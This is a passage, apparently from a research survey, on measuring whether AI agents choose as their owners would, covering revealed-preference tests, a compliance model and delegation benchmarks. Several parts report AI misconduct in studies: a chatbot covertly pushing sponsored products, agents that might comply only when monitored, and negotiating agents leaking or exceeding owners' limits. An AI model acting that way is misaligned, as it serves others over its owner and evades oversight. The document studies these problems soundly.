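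A study of letters comes closer to an agent's work. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, had 360 Americans imagine that they had invested $10,000 in a start-up and had written a letter supporting it with an AI assistant. They then decided to withdraw and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling the investment. The assistant followed a script, and for 60 participants it produced a letter that only suspended the investment. Of these, 45 sent the letter. When Yang asked those 45 what they now intended, 34 said they intended to suspend the investment.

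A researcher who asked only afterwards would have recorded those 34 letters as what the owners wanted. But the swap didn't cause all of the changes of mind. Of the people whose assistant wrote the letter they had asked for, 43% also ended up preferring suspension, compared with 70% of those who got the wrong letter. People who got the wrong letter didn't feel that the assistant was trying to change their minds any more than those who got the right one.

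### Liking an option more after choosing it

Since the 1950s, psychologists have believed that choosing something makes people like it more. In the usual experiment, a person ranks 15 items, chooses between the ones she put 7th and 9th, and then ranks all 15 again. On average, the chosen item moves up and the rejected one moves down. The sum of the two movements is called the spread. If an agent's choices had the same effect on its owner, her approval would partly be a result of the choice instead of a judgement about it.

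Chen and Risen argue in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the experiment would produce a spread even if nobody's tastes changed. Suppose two people both rank a Monet 7th and a Chagall 9th. Rankings are imperfect measures of taste, so the choice that follows adds information. If one chooses the Monet, she probably does prefer it. If the other chooses the Chagall, he probably ranked the Monet too high. When they rank the prints again, with unchanged tastes, she will tend to keep the Monet ahead and he will tend to move the Chagall up. Both results favour the chosen print, so they count as spread.

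Chen and Risen tested this by having half of their participants choose only after the second ranking, so the choice could not have influenced that ranking.

| | Chose before second ranking | Chose after second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (80 students) | 2.20 places | 1.75 places |
| Second experiment (100 students) | 1.94 places | 0.94 places |

The figures in the right-hand column can't be an effect of choosing. They account for about four fifths of the spread in the first experiment and half in the second, where students knew they would receive the print they chose. The remaining difference was at most one place out of 15 and wasn't statistically significant in either experiment (p = 0.06 in the second).

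Later work suggests that the effect is real all the same. Alós-Ferrer and Shi show in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is wrong as stated, though it holds in a particular case. This doesn't affect the two experiments. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled studies that avoid the flaw Chen and Risen identified, and concluded in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* that choosing does change what people like.

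Swapped faces provide a good test because the face a person appears to have chosen is the one she originally rejected. Johansson et al. (2013) let people choose again from the same pairs after a swap. They more often picked the face they had first rejected, and rated it as more attractive. Chen and Risen's argument predicts the opposite, because the first choice showed that people preferred the other face.

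In all these experiments, though, people had made the choice themselves or thought they had. An owner knows that her agent chose the hotel, so she may feel no need to defend that choice, though she may still want to defend her decision to use an agent. Until somebody tests this, it is unclear how much the effect inflates her approval.

Chen and Risen's argument also applies to studies of agents. Suppose a researcher looks only at hotels that owners approved and finds that the owners like them more than their earlier questionnaires implied. Some of this increase would appear even if the agent had picked hotels at random, because selecting approved hotels also selects cases where the questionnaire happened to score a hotel too low. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that the agent predicted the owners' preferences better than their own answers did.

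### Blind comparisons, decoys and delayed questions

An owner can easily approve the agent's choice of hotel, because she doesn't have to reject another one to do so. A researcher can make approval harder by showing her the agent's choice next to its closest competitor, unlabeled and in random order, and asking which she prefers. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) used this approach with written advice. Raters ranked four replies to the same post without ties, with the sources hidden and the order shuffled. They then ranked the replies again by likely long-term impact. A researcher could similarly ask the owner which hotel she expects to be happier with in a month.

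When owners choose blind between the agent's hotel and a runner-up, an agent that knew nothing about its owner would have its hotel picked half the time, so 50% is the baseline. Suppose owners approve 90% of bookings when they hear what the agent chose, but pick the agent's hotel only 55% of the time in the blind comparison. Most of the approval then means that owners would have accepted either hotel. The runner-up should come from a separate search, since an agent that nominates its own could look good by choosing a poor one. Owners also have to make the comparison before they learn what the agent booked.

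Decoys measure how readily an owner approves of anything. The researcher occasionally reports a choice that the agent didn't make, as in the experiments with faces and jam, and records whether she approves. Let R be her approval rate for the agent's real choices and D her approval rate for decoys that she would reject if she thought about them. If she approves without thinking equally often in both cases, that happens with probability D. The share of real choices that she would approve on proper inspection, w, then satisfies

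R = D + (1 − D)w, so w = (R − D) / (1 − D)

If an owner approves a share R of the agent's choices and a share D of decoys, then w = (R − D)/(1 − D) estimates the share of the agent's choices she would approve if she inspected them. This formula has the same form as Cohen's kappa. With R at 90% and D at 60%, w is 75%. With R still at 90% but D at 85%, w is only a third. The estimate is too low if she would really have liked some of the decoys.

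The decoys can come from another owner's agent, which would test whether approval depends on the particular owner. In Fell's study, where the agents resembled one another, participants might have been almost as pleased with the choices of a stranger's agent. Decoys have to be rare, because people who catch one start looking for others. For this reason, Johansson and colleagues also calculated detection rates without the trials after a person's first discovery. Owners should agree in advance to receive a few false reports, and the researcher has to correct each one before the owner acts on it.

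An owner's approval can also depend on when she is asked. If she has only seen a hotel booking confirmation, she can't know about the noise from the street. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), students who got no feedback on how an assistant's advice had turned out relied on helpful and unhelpful assistants alike, while those who got feedback came to rely on them to different degrees. After the trip, the owner has this kind of feedback, but luck can also affect her answer, since a storm can spoil a stay at a well-chosen hotel. By then she may also have forgotten the alternatives or grown fond of what she got. Asking her both immediately and later would show how much her answer depends on timing. Returns and cancellations also reveal some changes of mind without the owner being asked.

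Even asking owners later may miss something they never find out. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, and secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When a chatbot had instructions to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% when an ordinary search engine placed those books near the top.

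Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead, so showing approval meant giving up $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the rate did not differ significantly between people the chatbot had persuaded and people who had used the search engine. Because the sponsored books were selected at random, the chatbot had steered people for reasons unrelated to their tastes. Their willingness to keep the books did not reveal this, though they may have been just as happy with their books as the search engine users were.

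Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points where the chatbot had tried to persuade people, and by about one point with the search engine. The drop may partly reflect annoyance at the manipulation rather than a lower opinion of the book. The size of the offer also matters, since almost everyone in a pilot took the cash when offered $2. By varying the offer, a researcher could estimate how much each owner values her agent's choice before and after she learns how the agent made it.

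## Testing an agent's choices for consistency with its owner's preferences

An owner and her agent may never choose from the same set of options, leaving no pair of choices to compare. Economists instead infer preferences from choices. If the owner takes one option when she could have had another, she reveals how she ranks the two, and an agent that acts on her preferences shouldn't reveal the opposite ranking elsewhere. *Should I State or Should I Show?* used people's past choices to inform an agent of their preferences. Researchers can also use past choices to check whether an agent's choices conflict with its owner's preferences.

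The method shows whether one set of preferences could explain both the owner's choices and the agent's. If none could, that is evidence that the agent doesn't choose as its owner would have. But the method doesn't measure how often the agent chooses what its owner would have chosen, and it doesn't show whether she endorses the agent's choices or benefits from them.

### Two purchases that contradict each other

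Suppose coffee and tea both cost $1 a packet, and an owner buys 8 packets of coffee and 2 of tea, written (8, 2). She could have bought (2, 7) for a dollar less. If she would rather have more than less, she must prefer (8, 2) to (2, 7), because she could have bought (2, 7) and another packet for the same money. Later the price of tea rises to $2, and her agent, shopping for her, buys (2, 7).

| | Price of coffee, tea | Cost of (8, 2) | Cost of (2, 7) | Bought |
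|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | $1, $1 | $10 | $9 | (8, 2) |
| Agent | $1, $2 | $12 | $16 | (2, 7) |

The agent also passed over a cheaper basket that she had chosen. No single set of preferences in which more is better than less is consistent with both purchases.

Basket A is "revealed preferred" to basket B if the buyer chose A when B was affordable. If B is also revealed preferred to C, then A is revealed preferred to C. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that if A is revealed preferred to B, the buyer must never buy B when A would have cost strictly less. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the idea to Paul Samuelson, who stated a version for direct comparisons in 1938, and Hendrik Houthakker, who extended it to chains in 1950.

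In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies this condition if and only if some utility function explains all of them. A utility function gives every basket a number, with higher numbers for baskets the buyer likes better, and it explains a purchase if no affordable basket has a higher number. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, gives the theorem in a form that a computer can check. Each purchase *t* needs a number u_t, for how good the basket is, and a positive number λ_t, for how much an extra dollar was worth at the time. For every two purchases *s* and *t*, these must satisfy

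u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t × (cost of basket *s* − cost of basket *t*, both at the prices of purchase *t*)

At the owner's prices, the agent's basket costs $9 and hers costs $10, so the agent's basket must be worse than hers by at least λ_owner. At the agent's prices, her basket costs $12 and the agent's costs $16, so hers must be worse than the agent's by at least 4 × λ_agent. Each basket would have to be worse than the other, so no such numbers exist.

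### Why a pass proves little

The agent had $16 to spend at the new prices. Its choice contradicts its owner's purchase only if it buys four packets of coffee or fewer. It could have bought six packets of coffee and five of tea, or 16 packets of coffee and no tea, and passed the test either way, even though she would presumably have been much happier with one than the other.

An agent that picked a random point on its budget line would buy more than four packets of coffee 75% of the time, so it would fail this test only 25% of the time. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) describes this common way of measuring a test's power, which is to generate random purchases and count the share that fail. It also describes predictive success, which is the pass rate of real purchases minus the pass rate of random ones. If 90% of agents passed a test that 75% of random shoppers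 would pass, the test's predictive success would be only 15 percentage points.

With some budgets, the test can't detect any inconsistency. If the agent had shopped at the owner's old prices with $20 instead of $10, she couldn't have afforded any basket that cost the full $20. Her purchase would be no evidence of how she ranked those baskets, so the agent could buy any of them without contradicting her.

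A researcher who controls the agent's budget can make the test harder to pass by chance. With $12 at the new prices, the agent can just afford the owner's old basket. Because tea has become more expensive, the agent has no reason to buy more of it than she did, and any basket with fewer than eight packets of coffee contradicts her purchase. A shopper choosing at random would now fail two thirds of the time.

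*Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (Seror, 2025) analyzed 26 months of food purchases by 480 American households. On average, the probability that two different households' purchases were consistent with each other was 0.99. If strangers' purchases are consistent this often, consistency between an agent's purchases and its owner's is hardly evidence that the agent knows her preferences. At the least, the researcher should also pool the agent's purchases with those of other owners, to see whether they fit its owner's purchases better than a stranger's.

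Seror found much more disagreement by sorting the whole population into groups whose combined purchases satisfied GARP. Two households were in the same group only 37% of the time. Even when two households' purchases don't contradict each other directly, a third household's purchase can link them in a chain that violates GARP. The owner's purchases can supply such links too, so pooling fifty of them with the agent's gives a much stricter test than pooling one.

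Castillo and Freer, in *Revealed Differences*, give another example of how much a strict test can miss. They took 29,550 choices by 1,182 people, ignored who had made which, and sorted them into only eleven groups, each of which satisfied GARP.

### Allowing for the owner's own contradictions

A set of choices violates GARP whether the contradiction in it is worth ten cents or ten dollars. To measure how serious the contradictions are, economists usually calculate Afriat's critical cost efficiency index. They multiply every budget by a number *e* between 0 and 1, so that a purchase counts as preferred to another basket only if the other basket would have cost at most *e* times what the buyer spent. The index is the highest *e* at which no contradiction remains.

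In the coffee example, the owner's purchase counts as choosing her basket over the agent's as long as $9 is no more than *e* × $10. The agent's purchase counts as choosing its basket over hers as long as $12 is no more than *e* × $16. The contradiction requires both conditions to hold, so it disappears once *e* falls below 0.9. The pooled index is therefore 0.9, which means one preference could explain both purchases if each buyer may waste a tenth of the budget.

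Andrews notes that the index can equal 1 even though GARP fails, when a basket costs exactly as much as the one bought. This flaw matters for the $12 budget. Giving the agent $12.50 avoids it and catches more disagreements, but the index could then never fall below 12/12.50, or 0.96, which can make each disagreement look smaller.

Economists haven't agreed on how high the index must be. Cherchye and colleagues list cut-offs of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 from earlier work, and mention that Hal Varian, who suggested 0.95, admitted his reasons were mainly sentimental. They propose comparing a person's index with the index she would have if she ignored prices. They keep the budgets fixed, shuffle the proportions in which she bought the goods, and calculate the index for each arrangement. In their example, nine purchases had an index of 0.984, and 2.49% of the 362,880 possible arrangements scored at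 least as high.

To adapt this test to an agent, a researcher would keep the owner's purchases fixed and shuffle only the agent's. If many of the shuffled arrangements fit the owner's purchases as well as the real one does, the agent's responses to prices are no evidence that it shares her preferences. In simulations with two goods and an index of 0.99, the original test detected consistent shoppers 55% of the time with eight purchases, at a 10% significance level, and nearly always with twenty.

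Real owners also contradict themselves. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) had 1,182 Dutch adults divide points between two accounts 25 times, at varying prices. A random draw then decided which account paid out. The average index was 0.881. In slides on the same experiment, Silverman (2015) gives a median of 0.930, with a tenth of people at 0.676 or below.

The index can only fall or stay the same as purchases are added, so an owner whose own index is 0.88 will have a pooled index of 0.88 or less with any agent, including a perfect copy of herself. The researcher therefore has to measure how far the index falls when the agent's purchases are added to hers. Castillo and Freer apply such a rule, calling two people "revealed different" if their pooled index is lower than either person's own by more than some margin. In the coffee example, each buyer made a single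 purchase, which can't contradict itself, so both start with an index of 1. The pooled index of 0.9 makes them revealed different for any margin under 0.1. If the owner's other purchases had already put her index at 0.85, the same disagreement over coffee and tea would not have lowered it.

The rule tends to underestimate differences, as Castillo and Freer acknowledge, but it still separated the 1,182 people in the same Dutch sample into 131 types. For a personal agent, the rule should compare the pooled index with the owner's index alone, since the question is whether the agent's purchases fit her preferences as well as her own do. The current rule uses the lower of the two individual indices, so an agent that chose erratically, and therefore had a low index, would be hard to tell apart from anyone.

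A researcher can use the owner's own purchases to set the margin of error, much as retest agreement does for a match rate. The researcher first pools two sets of twenty purchases by the owner, then pools the first set with twenty purchases the agent made on the same budgets. If the index falls from 0.93 to 0.90 in both cases, the agent's choices are about as consistent with the owner's as her own are with each other.

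A related test can show which way an agent errs. Demuynck, Potoms and Rigaux (2024) look only at contradictions in which one person faces a lower relative price for a particular good. Here, coffee was relatively cheaper for the agent than for its owner, yet the agent bought less of it. If the agent liked coffee at least as much as its owner does, she would have bought no more than two packets on the agent's budget, which would contradict her own earlier purchase. The agent must therefore care less about coffee than she does.

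Testing an agent's choices without its owner's is much less informative. Andrews cites an experiment in which even GPT-3.5 had an average index above 0.997, higher than people's in comparable designs, and stresses that a model can be perfectly coherent while pursuing terrible aims. For example, an agent that always bought whatever paid its maker the highest commission would pass this test. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) pooled different models' choices to sort the models into types, but it compared the models with each other, not with an owner.

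Passing the test, even with the owner's purchases included, would not show that the agent's choices were good for her. In the Dutch experiment, someone who put every point into the same account would have had an index of 1, although the other account was often cheaper and just as likely to pay. To catch this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the accounts swapped, because a sensible person's choices should be consistent with their mirror images. Adding these lowered the average index from 0.881 to 0.733.

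### Alignment and compliance

GARP assumes that a buyer with fixed preferences always makes the same choice from the same menu. Suleymanov's model of an agent that mixes its owner's preferences with its own, called the Luce Alignment Model, allows choices to vary. It rests on a rule named after the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which a person chooses each option with a probability proportional to its utility. The owner's utilities are *u*, and *v* are the utilities the agent would follow if it were acting for nobody. When it acts for her, the probability that it picks option *x* from a menu is

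α × u(x) / Σu(y) + (1 − α) × v(x) / Σv(y)

where each sum covers all the options *y* on the menu. The number α is the agent's compliance, the probability that it follows its owner and not itself. Alignment is the similarity between *u* and *v*.

For example, an agent might order its owner's lunch. The owner's utilities for noodles, pizza and curry are 4, 1 and 5. The agent's are 1, 4 and 1, and its compliance is 3/4. The table gives the choice probabilities in the same order.

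| | Noodles or pizza | Noodles, pizza or curry |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | 80%, 20% | 40%, 10%, 50% |
| Agent acting for nobody | 20%, 80% | 16.7%, 66.7%, 16.7% |
| Agent acting for the owner | 65%, 35% | 34.2%, 24.2%, 41.7% |

When the agent chooses for its owner, its odds of picking noodles over pizza are 1.86 to 1 if those are the only options, but 1.41 to 1 if curry is also available. Under Luce's rule, the odds would be the same in both cases, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The owner's odds are 4 to 1 with or without curry.

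The agent's odds change because curry takes half of the orders it would have placed on her behalf, but only a sixth of those it would have placed for itself. Among the remaining noodle and pizza orders, the share that reflects the agent's own taste rises from 25% to about 36%. Suleymanov proves that the odds change on some menu whenever an agent has different tastes from its owner and complies only some of the time. They needn't change on every menu. If curry were worth 5 to the agent as well, it would take half of both kinds of order, and the odds would stay at 1.86 to 1.

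The distinction between alignment and compliance matters if compliance later changes. A fully compliant agent and a fully aligned one would both order noodles over pizza 80% of the time. Suppose an update cuts compliance to one half. The aligned agent would still order noodles 80% of the time, because its own taste is the same as hers. An agent with the tastes in the table would order them 50% of the time.

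### What a researcher can recover from both parties' choices

If the researcher has both the owner's and the agent's choices, her utilities follow from her own odds. Compliance takes another step. Write A for the agent's choice probabilities and H for the owner's, with a subscript 3 for the menu that includes curry and 2 for the menu without it. The instability of the agent's odds is

Δ = A₃(noodles) × A₂(pizza) − A₃(pizza) × A₂(noodles)

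which would be zero if the odds were the same on both menus. Here it is 0.342 × 0.35 − 0.242 × 0.65, or −0.0375. A second quantity, Φ, adds up what happens when one party's probabilities on the larger menu are combined with the other's on the smaller one:

Φ = A₃(noodles) × H₂(pizza) − A₃(pizza) × H₂(noodles) + H₃(noodles) × A₂(pizza) − H₃(pizza) × A₂(noodles)

This gives Φ = −0.05. Under the model, Δ/Φ always equals compliance, and −0.0375/−0.05 matches the agent's compliance of 3/4. The researcher can then subtract the owner's part from the agent's choices to find the agent's own tastes. On the smaller menu, the agent would choose noodles for itself with probability (65% − 0.75 × 80%)/0.25 = 20%.

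The calculation fails if the agent's probabilities are identical to the owner's, because full compliance and full alignment produce the same data. If the agent's probabilities differ from the owner's but satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), compliance must be zero.

These formulas use exact probabilities, but a researcher would have to estimate them from a limited number of orders. With about 600 orders from each menu, the change from 1.86 to 1.41 would only just be statistically significant. Collecting that many is feasible if the researcher can give the agent the same menus repeatedly, but an owner who orders one lunch a day would need more than three years.

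The model also describes how often each option is chosen, not whether the agent and its owner choose the same one on a particular day. As with the comedies and documentaries, an agent that always chose noodles over pizza would match its owner more often than a fully compliant agent whose choices varied independently of hers. Under the model, though, the agent that always chose noodles would be less faithful.

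People's own choices may violate IIA too. Suppose an owner divides her lunches equally between udon and pizza. If ramen becomes available, she may split her noodle days evenly between udon and ramen and eat pizza as often as before. Her odds of choosing udon over pizza would fall from 1:1 to 1:2. A researcher who has data on her choices can see this and conclude that the model doesn't fit her. If the researcher had only the agent's choices, an agent that copied her perfectly would appear to depart from her preferences.

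### What the agent's choices show on their own

Once an owner has delegated a kind of decision entirely, only the agent's choices can be observed. Suleymanov shows how to recover both the owner's and the agent's utilities from these choices, using an example with four options. The owner's utilities are (1, 2, 4, 5), the agent's are (1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2), and compliance is 3/4.

The analyst sets the first option's utility at 1 for both parties, then uses changes in the agent's odds between the first two options as other options are added or removed to derive a cubic equation for the second option's utility. Its solutions are 2, 0.8 and about 1.34, of which two are the true utilities and one is spurious. Each pair of solutions implies a level of compliance. The pair 2 and 0.8 implies 3/4 or 1/4, the pair 2 and 1.34 implies about 0.41 or 0.59, and the remaining pair implies a negative number. Because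 compliance must be the same for every option, repeating the calculation for the third and fourth options leaves only 3/4 or 1/4.

We can't tell from the data which of these is true. In the lunch example, the orders would be the same if the owner were the one who loved pizza and the agent preferred curry and noodles but obeyed her a quarter of the time. An analyst can work out which preferences are the owner's by assuming that the agent usually obeys, or by asking the owner a few times whether she would like noodles or pizza.

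Suleymanov suggests comparing compliance in the laboratory with compliance in everyday use, since an agent might comply only when it detects monitoring. The laboratory would also help label the sets of utilities, because the owner's choices there show which set is hers. But this works only if the agent's understanding of her tastes is the same in both settings.

A more serious problem with agent-only data is that the analyst recovers only the agent's estimate of the owner's utilities. Suppose an owner would choose pizza over noodles 80% of the time, but she ordered noodles for a visiting friend all through March, and her agent concluded that noodles are her favourite. The agent has no tastes of its own and fully follows what it believes are hers, so it orders noodles 80% of the time. Its odds of choosing noodles over pizza are the same on every menu, so the analyst finds no sign of a second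 set of preferences. Yet if her choices and the agent's vary independently, they match on only 32% of days (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Years of further orders would show the same pattern, because the agent is consistently wrong about her.

An owner whose preferences change with the weather can cause the opposite mistake. If she wants something light on three days out of four and something heavy on the fourth, a faithful agent's orders may reflect two sets of utilities. Both sets are hers, but the analyst would attribute one to the agent.

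### Agents that misread the menu

An agent can also misunderstand the options. *Choice via AI* models an agent that forms its own version of each menu and then picks the option it ranks highest in that version. The agent may overlook some options or add others that were never on the menu. The model's one restriction on these versions is that if one menu contains another, the agent's version of the larger menu must contain its version of the smaller one.

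This rules out some behaviour. Suppose an agent books the 9:45 when its owner asks for a Friday flight, but a 6:10 on Thursday when she asks for a flight on either day. The agent considered the 9:45 for the narrower request, so it must have considered it for the wider one too. It evidently ranks the Thursday flight higher. Now suppose it books the Thursday flight when she asks for a morning departure, but the 9:45 when she asks for a departure at any time. By the same reasoning, it ranks the 9:45 higher. No ranking fits all four bookings, however badly the agent misread the requests. The paper calls the condition that excludes this pattern No Shifted Cycles, and proves that any agent whose choices satisfy it fits the model.

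An agent that booked a Thursday flight for a Friday request could pass the test, because the model allows for the agent misreading "Friday". Passing also doesn't reveal the agent's whole ranking. In one of the paper's examples, the choices show that the agent prefers *x* to *y*, but *z* could rank above both, below both or between them. All of the agent's recommendations could agree with the owner's preferences even if its own preferences differ, and the difference might appear only when it chooses from a new menu.

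The researcher can learn everything about the agent under a stronger condition, that its version of one menu contains its version of another only if the first menu really contains the second. Such an agent can still be wrong, but only by consistently taking one option for another, as if it had mixed up two airport codes. The researcher can detect this by offering each flight on its own and noting what the agent books. Once the researcher knows how the agent has relabelled the options, they can work out its ranking from its choices on larger menus.

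According to *Choice via AI*, if an agent may overlook options in any way at all, the fact that it books only flights on the menu reveals nothing about its preferences. Each flight it books could be the best of those it noticed, or the only one it noticed. A record of the search results it opened would help, and software can supply one more easily than a human assistant could.

### When the same behaviour has different effects on the owner

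Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) extend the problem from choices to their effects in *Welfare-Opaque Income*, a paper about income tax. They consider workers whose AI agents decide the workers' hours, for example by selecting shifts. Tax authorities have never known how productive a person could be. With delegation, they also don't know how the agent turned the person's preferences into working hours. The paper calls this combination double unobservability.

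If a worker chooses her own hours, she works until another hour's pay is just worth the effort, so a tax that makes her work slightly less does her almost no harm through the change in hours. That isn't true if an agent has chosen for her. Suppose another hour brings $20 after tax. If she would need $26 to make it worthwhile, the agent has overworked her, and each hour it cuts in response to the tax leaves her about $6 better off. If she would have worked it for $14, each hour the agent cuts leaves her about $6 worse off. Her income and the cut in her hours could be the same in both cases.

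Zhang and colleagues construct two kinds of example to prove that the usual tax data can't separate such cases. In one, workers' preferences stay the same but their agents act on them differently, while in the other, the agents behave the same way but the workers' preferences differ. The problem can arise even when an agent has no aims of its own, because it may misjudge what its user wants or how tiring her work is.

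The study also included 4,500 trials in which language models chose among work schedules that listed hours, income after tax, unmet needs, fatigue and an overall score. When instructed to serve the worker faithfully, the models always chose the schedule with the highest score. When given conflicting objectives, Claude mostly still chose the highest score, a GLM model mostly chose less work, a small GPT model mostly chose more, and Qwen chose more in some trials and less in others. Assuming that all agents err in the same direction would therefore be a mistake when correcting for delegation.

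The models' rankings agreed with the score much less when they were given only its formula than when they were given the score itself, and hardly at all when they were given only the underlying facts. An agent can thus have the right objective and still fail to work out which option meets it, and in a record of its choices, that failure could look the same as disobedience.

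## Tests with invented owners and paired scenarios

A researcher can test an agent without recruiting owners by inventing an owner and assigning her preferences, so that the right choice is known from the start. Another way is to give the agent two versions of a situation that differ in one feature, and check whether its choice changes when it should and stays the same when it shouldn't. Both designs are easy to repeat thousands of times. They help show whether the agent chooses what an owner would have chosen, but that owner is fictional or unspecified, and neither design provides evidence that an owner would endorse the agent's choice.

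### Shoppers with assigned needs

In November 2026, Visa (2026) published a test of 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a television or a laptop. The customer was another AI agent, which had a list of requirements, such as a 30-day return window or compatibility with a child's games console, and volunteered only some of them (Roberts, 2026). In one task, the customer mentioned that a relative had recommended a brand, but the model had to find out the customer's budget and need for a video format called HDR10+. To pass, a model had to uncover every requirement and then make the right decision, which was to buy nothing if no product fitted.

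The models passed 57.2% of runs overall, ranging from 28.9% for the worst to 82.2% for the best. Each model attempted every task three times, for a total of 45 runs. The best model passed 37 and the third-placed model passed 34 (76%), a difference too small to show which is the better shopper. The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of the time, and the five that uncovered the fewest passed 44.4%. Some of this difference arises because a run passes only if the model uncovers every requirement.

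In 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, the model still bought something. Visa failed any model that bought a product without having asked about everything, even if the product was suitable. This rule stops models from passing by luck, but it means that customers may have got a suitable product more often than the pass rate implies.

The models passed all three attempts at a task 34.2% of the time. That figure would be about 19% (0.572³) if every attempt had the same independent 57.2% chance of passing, and 57.2% if each model either always passed or always failed a given task. Whether an attempt passed therefore depended partly on the model and the task and partly on chance, so an owner whose agent has bought her one good television can't be sure it would do so again.

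In this test, an agent passes if it picks any television that meets the invented customer's requirements, so its pass rate doesn't measure how often it picks the one the customer would have chosen. Replays of real purchases, by contrast, accept only the product the shopper bought.

### Negotiating within assigned limits

*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) gives the invented owner limits as well as wishes. Its benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, contains 1,764 scenarios in which an agent negotiates over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. The owner is a simple program that tells the agent which terms it may accept on its own, which it must ask about first, and which it must never accept. In 30% of situations, the owner tightens the limit partway through. The other party is also a program with fixed rules. To succeed, an agent must reach an agreement within the limits,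 or walk away if none is possible, without exceeding its authority or revealing anything confidential.

Seventeen open-weight models had success rates ranging from 6% to 75% on the test scenarios. A rule-based agent succeeded in 92%, though Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios were constructed. Of the agreements the models reached, 48% broke at least one of the owner's rules.

Nearly all the models revealed the owner's limit more often than they broke it. In one scenario, an internet provider offered a $140 credit. The best-scoring model asked for $165 but added that its client would file a complaint over anything less than $145. The provider settled at $145.

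Because the other party follows fixed rules, Liu could measure how much stating the owner's limit reduces the owner's gain. The rule-based agent obtained on average 70% of the possible gain above the limit, but none when it also stated the limit. This is a worst case, because the other party's program always exploits a stated limit and current AI negotiators often don't. The best agents may also do better than the 6% to 75% range suggests, since the test covered no frontier models and allowed the models little or no reasoning before they replied.

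### What assigned preferences leave out

An invented owner's preferences are complete and stable. The customer in the television task has an answer to every question about her requirements. A real customer might not know what HDR10+ is, or might decide during the conversation that she doesn't care about gaming. If a customer holds back information, the agent can ask better questions. If a customer has no preference yet, those questions may help create one, as the trials of conjoint questionnaires suggest, and there is no answer key for scoring the agent. The owner in SovereignNegotiation-Bench changes her mind, but always at the third turn, and the agent receives the new limit as an exact number.

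Simulated people also behave differently from real people in conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, studied τ-bench, a benchmark in which a shop's or airline's AI agent helps a simulated customer. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models. The models were more cooperative than the people and more alike in style. The models also gave complete information early and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, the models tended to try something else without complaining. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers make the test too easy and inflate agents' success rates.

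The distortion can also go the other way. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of the benchmark's retail tasks, three at each of six levels of success with a simulated customer, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. The same agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants. The averages were close, but results on particular tasks differed more. Where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of the participants, and where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%. The first difference may be partly luck, because Seshadri and colleagues selected tasks that the agent had failed in five simulated runs, and it might have succeeded at some of them in a sixth.

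The agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer. On all 115 retail tasks, it was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testing with a single simulated customer also can't show that an agent serves some people worse than others. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of those who spoke African American Vernacular English.

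The participants in both studies were also playing assigned roles. They followed written instructions, such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, but didn't have to take the flight. The studies therefore show how people differ from language models when both have assigned goals. Agents might do even worse with owners who haven't yet worked out what they want.

### Changing a feature that should matter

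Paired scenarios let researchers test an agent without specifying all of an owner's preferences. Suppose an owner asks her agent to clean up the generated files in her Downloads folder. In one version, the agent is about to move an image to the Trash, where she could restore it for 30 days. In the other, it is about to delete the image permanently. A researcher may not know whether this owner would want the agent to ask first in either case, but can reasonably expect the agent to be at least as cautious in the second.

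The example comes from *DelegationBench*, for which Pochampally (2026) wrote 156 short scenarios, each with a proposed action. A model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. The scenarios include 48 matched pairs, 12 for each of four features: whether the owner requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether the agent could undo the action, and whether other people would see the result. Three computer-science students labelled every scenario with the response they thought right.

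Ten models agreed with the students' majority label between 50.6% and 73.4% of the time. To show how little this agreement might mean, Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule. It asks for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases suggesting something is missing, asks for permission if it finds one of 14 risky words outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. The rule agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models. But its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs, while the models' behaviour shifted in the expected direction in 22 to 34 of them.

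The keyword-matching rule shows that an agent can score well without responding to the features that ought to matter, though Pochampally wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios and it might not work elsewhere. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which agreed with the students most often, acted equally often in both scenarios of each of the 12 pairs about how serious a mistake would be.

One reason this can happen is that the students' labels often stayed the same within a pair. In one pair, the agent is about to move a meeting, and the owner has asked either for this or only for a report on conflicts in her calendar. Every model acted less often when nobody had requested the action, by at least 78 percentage points. But in 8 of the 12 pairs of this kind, most of the students would still have let the agent act, so a rule that gave the same answer in both scenarios could agree with them each time. The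 models were more cautious than the students, and it is unclear which group owners would agree with.

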